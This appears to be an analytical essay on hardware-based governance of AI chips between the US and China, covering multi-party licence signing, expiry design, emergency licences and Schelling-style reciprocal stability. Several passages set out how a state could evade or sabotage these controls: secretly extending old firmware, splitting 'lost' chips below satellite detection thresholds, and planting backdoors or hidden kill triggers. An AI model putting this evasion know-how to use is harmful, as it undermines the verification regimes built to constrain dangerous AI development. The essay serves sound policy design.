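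The third approver's key would also be a target. If someone destroyed every copy of it, chips would still require two signatures, and only Washington and Beijing could supply them, so each could again block the other by refusing to sign. A third key would also make theft more likely to succeed. Suppose a spy agency has a 2% chance of copying any one key. If there are two approvers and both must sign, a state that wants to approve its own updates has to steal the other approver's key. If any two of three approvers can sign, it can steal either of the other two keys, which raises its chance of success to about 4%.

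More approvers help only if they decide independently, because two solid blocs face the same dilemma as two states, however many members they have. Suppose there are five approvers, split into a bloc of three and a bloc of two. If chips need three signatures to keep running, the larger bloc can keep its own chips on and stop the smaller bloc's. If they need two, either bloc can keep its own chips on, and if they need four, either can stop the other's.

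Under some designs, a coalition could also remove an approver permanently. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change who may approve later updates and how many signatures those updates need. If two of three signatures were enough, two approvers could sign an update that deleted the third's public number from the list. Requiring all three to sign such a change would prevent this. The fixed public numbers in Petrie's embedded off-switch would also prevent it, but the approvers could never add a new member.

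### Unanimous changes and easier extensions

If every approver must sign each firmware update, a state that is an approver can block rule changes meant to harm it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one possible restriction that would forbid chips to train a model across more than 16 processors at once. An update containing this restriction would end frontier training wherever owners had to install it, even though every chip would still run.

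Requiring unanimous approval causes problems even when no approver is hostile. Aarne and Petrie point out that the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be, and that agreement comes more slowly as the group grows. That could be a serious weakness if AI developed faster than the approvers could negotiate.

Refusing to change the rules does no immediate harm as long as the old firmware keeps working. But if the old firmware has an expiry date, an approver can stop the chips by refusing to sign its replacement. Suppose version 7 expires on 31 March and one approver won't sign version 8. On 1 April every chip locks down, including those in countries that wanted the new version.

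The simplest way to remove this veto is to let firmware run indefinitely and leave owners free to decline updates. Nobody could then stop a chip by withholding a signature. Aarne and Petrie call this arrangement a ratchet, because owners would install only updates that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen but never tighten. If researchers discovered that a common training method was dangerous, for example, nobody could block it on existing chips.

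Aarne and Petrie prefer to require different numbers of signatures for changing the rules and for prolonging them. All approvers must sign new firmware, but one of them, or a majority, can extend the existing version. In the example, the talks on version 8 collapse in late March. One approver, or two if the rule requires a majority, signs a file that extends version 7 by three months. The chips keep running under the old rules, and the talks can resume. A state that dislikes version 8 can still block it, but blocking it no longer stops everyone's chips.

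This also changes who gains when talks fail. If failure stops all the chips, every state that depends on them is under pressure to compromise, but if version 7 stays in force, a state that likes it can wait. A country leading the AI race under permissive rules could refuse every new restriction and lose nothing. Keeping version 7 in force would therefore suit the leader better than a laggard that wanted to slow it down.

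With only two states, the arrangement reduces the dilemma but doesn't remove it. A majority would require both states, so requiring one for extensions would restore each state's veto. If one signature is enough, neither state can block the other's extensions. Each can then exempt itself from new rules, but not from existing ones, because an extension can't loosen those.

### Extending the old rules in secret

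Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could abuse easy extensions. If all the approvers learn of a new danger and sign version 8, which bans very large training runs, one of them could still quietly sign an extension of version 7 and load it in one of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that version 8 exists, so they accept the valid signature and keep working. The state can repeat this every three months.

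A state that cheats by staying on version 7 gains most when version 8 adds an important restriction. If version 8 banned the fastest known way to build more powerful AI, for example, the cheating state might be the only one still using that method. It would gain little by skipping a version that only corrected a reporting error.

One remedy is to require more signatures for an extension. If two of three approvers must sign, no state can extend the old rules for itself without another's help. But two approvers could then refuse to sign until the third meets their demands. As with licences, requiring more signatures makes secret extensions harder but also lets a smaller group block open ones.

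A second safeguard is to make each chip prove which firmware it is running with a signed statement, which the other approvers would check once version 8 was due. Rollback protection would keep an owner from installing version 8, getting the statement and then going back to version 7. It would not stop an owner from delaying the update, and a state that waited until all the others had installed version 8 would for a while be the only one able to break the new rules.

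A state could also claim that some chips were lost in transit and so could not report. One percent of the 1.12 million frontier chips attributed to China is about 11,200 chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The state could therefore split the chips it claimed to have lost between two sites and keep both below 10 megawatts.

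Aarne and Petrie's remaining idea is to restrict what each approver can sign. Each approver would keep its key inside a guarantee processor that numbered or dated everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting documents. A state that had signed version 8 for April to June could not sign an extension of version 7 for the same months. If it had secretly signed the extension first, its processor would not sign version 8, and the other approvers would notice the missing signature.

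They leave the details to further research. One difficulty would be the backup copies that guard a key against destruction, because a copy kept outside such a processor could sign the conflicting extension. Petrie and Aarne note that proving an approver did not sign something would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. The other approvers would have to be sure they knew of every such device, and a government planning to cheat would hide one.

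### Chips that only report

States could avoid arguing over who may stop chips by building chips that nobody can stop remotely. An agreement could rely only on the mechanisms that O'Gara and colleagues classify as providing visibility. For example, a chip might record how much computation a training run used and sign the record, which the chip's owner would give to the other states. The chip would keep working even if the owner refused to share it.

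Reporting chips need no expiring licences or forced updates. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient, because each report would state which set of rules the chip had checked. The hardware could also be simpler, because the enclosure only has to show inspectors that someone opened it. If a chip enforces rules, its enclosure has to disable the chip when someone tampers with it, and the 2024 memo suggests doing this with nanothermite, a fast-burning powder.

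If a state broke the agreement or stopped reporting, the others would have to respond by other means, such as sanctions or dropping the limits on their own AI projects. Aarne and Petrie think relying on these responses would make the agreement more stable than enforcing it through the chips, since the honest states wouldn't have to unlock anything before responding. They make an exception for the case where a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, but in April 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible.

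Reporting chips can't do everything that governed chips can. A smuggler, or a government that had hidden them in a secret data centre, could use them without reporting. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could rebuild trust after a genuine loss by verifiably denying licences to the missing chips, but that would work only if the chips needed licences. A treaty based on reports alone could also collapse within days if one state withdrew and the rest followed.

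Few detailed proposals take this approach. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include verification mechanisms on the chip. All of these except a 2025 proposal by Baker and colleagues also include a kill switch, firmware licences or both.

Whether a monitoring device can only report on a chip or can also cut it off depends on where designers put it. A prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures the chip's power use in fine detail. A meter that only reads the power supply can't block the chip's work, but it also reveals little about that work. Petrie and Aarne also describe an "interlock", a guarantee processor that all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through. This position lets it check reports far more thoroughly, but also lets it cut the chip off. States that wanted more trustworthy reports might therefore have to install hardware that could stop their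 chips after a firmware change.

### Processors built by rival blocs

Aarne and Petrie's paired design moves the two-state dilemma from the signatures to the hardware. Each chip carries a security processor from each bloc and locks down if their outputs differ, so either bloc could stop the chips. The chip could instead run whenever either processor allowed it. Neither bloc could then lock the other's chips, but a single backdoor would be enough to escape the rules.

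A bloc could use this power without a network connection by designing its processor to start giving wrong answers on a certain date. The chips would then stop even in an isolated data centre. Ordinary faults could also stop chips. If two processors disagreed by accident once in a million hours, a country with a million chips would lose about one chip an hour, which could repeatedly interrupt a large training run.

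In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues (2017) studied the same trade-off in devices that guard secret keys. They divided each key among several security chips, so that no chip ever held all of it, and built a prototype with 120 chips. If all t chips in a group must take part, the key stays safe even when t − 1 are malicious, but one malicious chip can stop the group from working. If only k of the t chips are needed, the group still works when up to t − k don't take part, but k malicious chips can together misuse the key.

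Mavroudis and colleagues chose to require every chip to take part, because an operator can more easily notice and replace a chip that stops working than one that leaks secrets. That makes sense for a bank or a software company, but two rival blocs can't replace each other so easily, and a refusal by one at the start of a war might do its damage before anyone replaced any parts. They also warn that spare groups don't help against sabotage if each contains a chip from the same compromised supplier. In the paired design, every AI chip in both countries would contain a processor from the other bloc, so one hidden instruction could stop them all.

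Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority. A single saboteur could then neither lock the chip nor release it. But the blocs would have to agree on a third manufacturer, which could combine with either of them, just as a third approver could. The extra hardware would be affordable. In their example, adding a second processor raises security costs from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price, so a third might bring them to about 15%.

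Another component has to compare the processors' answers, and anyone who tampered with it could override them all. Aarne and Petrie propose protecting it with several nested enclosures, each designed and built by a different bloc. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since the builder would want those enclosures to be hard to open. They reject the same swap for the processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism might let the bloc that built it restrict its rival's chips.

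### Hidden ways to stop a chip

A signature rule limits the power to disable a chip only if there is no other way to stop it. An AI accelerator contains many small processors with their own firmware. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia chip reportedly has 10 to 40 of them, and some run a system processor that can reach everything on the chip, including its memory controllers. Other companies make and sign the firmware for some of the parts around the chip.

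Suppose that Washington, Beijing and Brussels share control of licences under a two-of-three rule, while Nvidia alone signs the firmware for its system processor. Washington could order the company to make a routine update halt the chip on a certain date. Chinese owners who installed the update would then lose the use of their chips, even if all three approvers had signed valid licences. The owners could refuse all updates, but their chips would keep any security flaws the updates would have fixed.

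A backdoor in the circuits would be worse, because owners couldn't avoid it by declining updates. Petrie's list of attacks on his embedded off-switch includes a factory saboteur misusing the security blocks. These blocks can already halt the chip, so the saboteur would only need to add a second way to trigger them. The approved design might also contain such a flaw. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they expect a weakness in physical defences to be even harder to spot.

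No number of tests can prove that a chip has no backdoor, although a state can prove that one exists by demonstrating it once. When Beijing accused NVIDIA in 2025 of having kill switches in its chips, the company could only deny it, and Beijing restricted purchases anyway. NVIDIA also objects to building in a switch that everyone knows about, and Tom's Hardware quotes it calling such mechanisms "permanent flaws" and "a gift to hackers".

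Several precautions would make a backdoor harder to hide:

- Rival states could design the security processor together and make each side justify every choice, so that a strange one would attract attention.
- They could publish the design for outside experts to analyse.
- They could use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can configure after manufacture. Their regular structure may make physical tampering easier to see, and outsiders can audit the configuration.
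- An international body could assign finished chips to buyers at random, so that a bloc that had sabotaged one batch couldn't steer it to its rival.

These measures would work best on a small security processor designed for inspection. They would do little about the rest of the accelerator, whose design the manufacturer keeps secret for commercial reasons. A government that distrusted the manufacturer could demand that the approvers also sign the firmware for every other part that could stop the chip. Nvidia would then need the consent of at least two governments to fix an ordinary bug, and even urgent security patches would have to wait for their approval.

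Petrie and Aarne's system can require fewer signatures for small updates, such as changing a setting within an agreed range, than for new firmware. The manufacturer could then adjust the chips without asking every government each time. But the range would have to exclude any setting that could halt the chip or slow it badly, and the approvers would need to understand the manufacturer's secret design well enough to identify those settings.

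## Delays, fallbacks and shared losses that make a shut-off less tempting

Requiring several signatures limits who can stop a chip. Designers can also reduce what anyone gains from a sudden shut-off by changing what happens when a signature doesn't arrive. The chips might keep running for weeks, slow down, or continue only some kinds of work. Alternatively, whoever withheld the signature might have their own chips stop too.

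| Design | Reward for striking first | Harm to the victim | Time to correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long licences with staggered expiry dates | Lower | Delayed | Weeks, though some chips stop at once |
| Compulsory notice | Lower | Delayed | The whole notice period |
| Gradual slowing | Lower at first | Spread over time | Yes, if someone notices the slowdown |
| Baseline ruleset | Unchanged for a state racing to build better AI | Much lower | None added, but errors cost less |
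| Exemptions for critical services | Little changed | Lower | None added, but errors cost less |
| One approval for all chips | Much lower, unless the refuser has unlocked its own | Unchanged | None added, but accidents look less like attacks |

### Time for diplomats, and for a forbidden training run

Long licences with evenly spread expiry dates are the simplest of these measures. Two weeks after the attacker refuses to renew them, only 16% of chips with 90-day licences have stopped, so the attacker gains little at first and the victim can wait for better evidence.

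The same delay protects a state that breaks an agreement. Suppose the two countries have banned very large training runs, and one of them secretly starts a run that takes 60 days. If all its chips received 90-day licences that day, it can finish even if its rival discovers the run immediately and refuses to renew the licences.

In practice the rival would need time to discover the run and decide what to do. The licences run out before the run ends only if

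days before the refusal + longest time left on any licence < length of the run.

If the rival takes 20 days to start refusing renewals, every chip must have less than 40 days left on its licence at that point for all of them to stop before the run ends on day 60. Evenly spread 90-day licences also fail this test, because 56% of the country's chips would still have valid licences on day 60, and the cheating state could have used those chips for the run. With 39-day licences, the last chip stops on day 59, just in time, but more than a third stop in the first two weeks of the refusal, while diplomats are still talking.

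Requiring advance notice eases the conflict. A treaty could make each government announce two weeks ahead that it will refuse to renew the other's chips, though a government planning a surprise would ignore the rule. Renewing early is more reliable. If the authority tops up each chip's allowance to 39 days of operation whenever it falls to 14, every chip has between 14 and 39 days left on the day of a refusal.

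| Days since the refusal | Stopped: 90-day licences | Stopped: 39-day licences | Stopped: 39-day licences renewed 14 days early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| 14 | 16% | 36% | 0% |
| 28 | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| 39 | 43% | 100% | 100% |

Early renewal also makes a quick reply less dangerous. Beijing could match an American refusal within the hour, and neither country's chips would stop working for two weeks. If the refusal turned out to be a fault, both could start signing again before then.

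The reserve also helps a cheating state. If the forbidden run was using half the country's chips and had 40 days to go, it needs the equivalent of 20 days' work from all of them. In the 39 days after a refusal, the chips could do only 19.5 days' worth under ordinary 39-day licences, but 26.5 with early renewal. Early renewal would let an owner finish the run if they could spread it over every working chip.

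Faster detection would help more than any choice of licence length. If the rival took 5 days to respond instead of 20, licences could last almost 55 days, so each day saved in detecting the run could give diplomats one more day.

### Slowing chips down

A chip whose licence had lapsed could also slow down in steps instead of stopping. When chips with staggered expiry dates stop one at a time, they can interrupt a large training run every few minutes. Slowing the chips keeps them all working together, so a translation service takes longer to answer but doesn't turn users away. If the licence lapsed by mistake, the authority can fix the error before it does much harm.

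For the same reason, slowing chips gradually is a poor way to stop a forbidden run. If every chip's speed fell steadily from 100% to zero over 60 days, the chips would still do as much work as in 30 days at full speed. A run that needed 30 more days at full speed would finish on the last day.

A mild slowdown may also be too easy to use. A government that would never stop a rival's chips over a tariff dispute might slow them by 10%, and then by 20% if that achieved nothing. The victim might mistake a small slowdown for a software fault, so the chips would need to report why they were running slowly.

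### Keeping essential services running

Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline ruleset, a limited set of computations that a chip can still run after its approval expires. They describe it as both a fallback and a bill of rights. Under it, a state could lose permission for new or dangerous work, but nobody could take away the basic uses.

A chip can't detect that it is serving a hospital, but it might be able to check how many other chips it is connected to, or whether the model it is running is on a signed list. The ruleset could therefore allow groups of up to 16 chips to run models that both governments had approved in advance. This would let translation and fraud checks continue while stopping frontier training.

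The distinction also suggests a way around the conflict over licence length. Permission to work in large clusters could last seven days, and permission for everything else could last 90 days. A rival that took 20 days to discover a forbidden run could then stop it by day 27, while ordinary services kept running for weeks. This works only if the chips can reliably detect a large run that someone has split across small groups of chips.

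The fallback's effect on stability depends on whether the victim can retaliate. Under the earlier illustrative values for doubtful retaliation, a state strikes once it sees a 25% chance of being struck. If a baseline ruleset halves what a state loses whenever its rival strikes, and leaves the value of a successful surprise attack at 0.90, the threshold rises to 40%. Each government can wait longer because being struck does less harm.

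When retaliation is certain, the same fallback can weaken deterrence. Suppose peace is worth 1 to a potential attacker, retaliation would subtract 0.55, and getting ahead in AI would add 0.40. Attacking is then worth 0.85, less than peace. If the fallback halves the loss from retaliation by keeping the attacker's basic services running, but still blocks the rival's frontier training, the attacker still gets its lead, so attacking is worth about 1.13.

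AI research could continue under a fallback, because a laboratory that used its existing models as programmers or research assistants could keep running them on small groups of chips.

#### Exempting chips instead of uses

Governments could instead give permanent licences to certain chips, such as those in hospitals, power companies and air traffic control. This is easier to build, since the chip doesn't have to identify what it is being used for, but an owner could move an exempt chip to another use. Exempting 10% of the 1.12 million frontier chips attributed to China would leave 112,000 chips that nobody could switch off, about as many as a frontier developer uses. Permanently restricting exempt chips to running in small groups would close most of this loophole.

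Aarne and Petrie expect that an agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. Military chips are harder to exempt. If the chips that process missile warnings were exempt, a shut-off during a trade dispute would not disable a nuclear command's missile warnings, but each government would have to tell its rival which chips those were and let inspectors check that they did nothing else.

### One approval for every chip

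If a single signed file renewed all governed chips in both countries, a state couldn't refuse to renew its rival's chips without stopping its own. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (2005) recalls that ancient despots who hated and distrusted each other drank wine from the same glass. A shared file would provide the same precaution, because the attacker would suffer at the same moment as the victim, even if the victim never retaliated.

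It should also calm some false alarms, because an accident would stop American and Chinese chips together.

A file that renews every chip also renews those that a criminal group has stolen. The approvers could add a list of excluded chips, but a state could then refuse to sign until the list included its rival's chips.

A common stoppage would also hurt the two countries unequally. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so it would lose about seven times as much. A Chinese government that expected to lose the AI race might accept its own losses to halt it. Requiring shared approval would therefore prevent a surprise attack but still let the lagging state stop both countries' chips, which the leader might find almost as threatening.

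Secret circumvention defeats the arrangement, because a ruler who has taken the antidote can safely poison the glass. Let u be the share of its own chips that a state has secretly unlocked. Suppose that losing all its computing would cost it 0.6, that being the only country with working chips would be worth an extra 0.3, and that both amounts change in proportion to u. Refusing to sign is then worth

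1 − 0.6(1 − u) + 0.3u = 0.4 + 0.9u.

With no unlocked chips, the state gets 0.4, compared with 1 from peace. Once it has unlocked more than two-thirds of its chips, refusing is worth more than peace. It could also claim to be a fellow victim, blame a fault and keep its unlocked chips running while the others looked for the cause.

Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for circumvention and report it to an international body, much as they do with nuclear weapons technology. A state that wanted to train frontier models outside the rules would have to compromise a great many chips, which would make it easier to catch. During a stoppage, satellites might also show whether the data centres of a state that refused to comply were still giving off heat. But an agency that found a flaw in the chips might prefer to keep it secret for its own government's use.

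### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

A delay helps little unless governments can use it to find out what went wrong. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Officials from both countries had discussed AI for seven hours in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024), they reached no concrete agreement and scheduled no further meeting.

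The two countries took up the subject again in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired that first round. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, after which each government published its own account of what they had agreed.

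ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council on an AI dialogue between the two countries. The White House said the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". The State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and put the next exchange "in November 2026". Both texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and commit the governments to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or mentions chips.

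China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that Beijing was also willing to keep talking to Washington through the new dialogue, Xinhua reported.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it aimed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

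VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that the channel was not yet operational and that the governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump spoke in favour of minimal safeguards but said they had not discussed definitions, iDNES.cz reported. Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained this, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. If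 such a rule applied to chips, it could forbid a licensing authority to retaliate automatically.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. In early December it was still unclear whether the round had taken place and, if so, whether it had settled anything.

Military contacts were further along. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a two-day meeting in Washington in early November on crisis communications and another in Shanghai on unsafe encounters at sea. Those officials could explain why two destroyers were approaching Taiwan, but they don't run the licence servers, so they might not be able to explain a chip outage.

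### What a channel would need to handle a suspected shut-off

Direct contact between senior officials offers little protection against a fault in the middle of the night. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for establishing a habit of talking before it is needed. For chips, that would mean round-the-clock duty officers on both sides who could reach the licensing authority's engineers and had already practised with a harmless outage.

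The officers would also need information to share with each other. In the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*, 李其 and Simon Hedlin point out that no American federal law expressly requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Bills that would require it have stalled in Congress, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadline for reports. If a company ran the licence server, the US government might learn of a failure from the Chinese government before the company reported it.

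The authority could agree in advance to share its server's records, which would help more than assurances because they would show whether chips in Japan and Germany had also gone without licences.

The channel could also carry advance notice of refusals. In the earlier crisis example, a missing licence was 83% likely to be deliberate. If nine out of ten deliberate refusals came with notice, an unannounced stoppage would be only 33% likely to be deliberate. That is a strong assumption, since a government planning a surprise attack is the least likely to give notice.

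The most useful addition would be a way to keep the chips running while both sides investigate. Each government could sign seven-day emergency licences for the other's chips and deposit them with a neutral country, which would release both sets at the same time. Neither government would then have to resume licensing first and lose its leverage. In the imagined breakdown with two-day licences, if the neutral country released the emergency licences after four hours, 8% of Chinese chips would have stopped by then, and engineers would find the expired certificate long before the week was over.

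Emergency licences would suit Petrie's firmware design better than his embedded off-switch. The off-switch accepts only a licence issued for a fresh random number, so it would have to generate some numbers in advance. The governments would also have to ration the emergency licences, perhaps to one release a year, because a state could falsely claim a fault to gain a week for a forbidden run.

### Schelling's case for reciprocal measures, and its critics

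Schelling made the general argument for arrangements like these in his 1960 essay on reciprocal measures. He thought two enemies share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both have it. A state may gain by giving up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack if its enemy does the same. The aim is to make retaliation more secure, so an agreement might require more weapons, or different ones, rather than fewer.

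He thought each side could keep the bargain without trusting the other, because it would expect the other to stop if it did. He also suspected that admitting their distrust would help them see what they had in common. A two-week reserve of licences fits this reasoning, because each government gives up the power to stop its rival's chips overnight and in return is protected from having its own stopped that way.

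*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* disputes the tradition that grew out of such work. It argues that Schelling and the American government wanted both to keep nuclear stability and to coerce the Soviet Union with nuclear threats, two aims that often conflict. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan for a "war of nerve" in which nuclear explosions would serve mainly as signals. The American official Paul Nitze objected that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first then twelve, until someone decided to use everything they had.

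The essay's other objections are that the strategists misread the history of surprise attacks and arms races, that nobody established how hard stability is to achieve or whether it is always desirable, and that pursuing stability can get in the way of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

The most serious objection to governed chips concerns coercion. Long licences, advance notice and a baseline ruleset weaken a lagging state's threat to stop the leader's chips, so the state with the most to gain from a veto over its rival's chips has the most reason to oppose these measures. If a government keeps the threat strong enough to bargain with, its rival still has much of its reason to be nervous.

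The United States, as the leading state, also has conflicting aims. In November 2026 it and nine partners signed a declaration against economic coercion and supply chain disruptions, under a US-founded initiative to reduce "coercive dependencies". Letting China withhold signatures from American data centres would create such a dependency. Allies whose chips needed the same signatures might look for chips without locks, much as a nuclear bargain between two powers can make their allies want their own weapons.

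Strategists also disagree about what stability means, and the two governments seem to as well. Chinese officials describe the AI dialogue as part of a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, says the United States seeks strategic stability too, but he insists on a favourable balance of power in the region. Negotiators could still agree on a licence reserve without agreeing on the term, because they can focus on the narrower question of how much either side could gain in the first two weeks.

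Schelling warned that technology can make an agreement outdated soon after it is signed. A warning satellite that reassures both sides one year may help an attacker choose targets the next. If a country's computing power doubles in seven months, a training run that took 60 days may take 30. A rival that needs 20 days to respond could then stop the run only if every licence expired less than 10 days later, so a 14-day reserve would let the run finish. The governments would have to keep renegotiating the reserve or find forbidden runs faster.

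A single measure can also favour one side. Long licences protect whichever state is more likely to cheat, and a shared approval is a greater burden on the state with more chips. Schelling thought that the more measures a package contained, the more these biases would cancel out, so the two governments might find it easier to agree on several of these designs together than on any one.

If governed chips came into use, the United States and China might not need a treaty to start renewing each other's licences two weeks early. By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything, and Schelling considered this genuine arms control. It lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States or China could end early renewal just as abruptly. But each could see from its own chips' meters whether the other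 was still renewing early, and a government that stopped would give its rival two weeks' warning.
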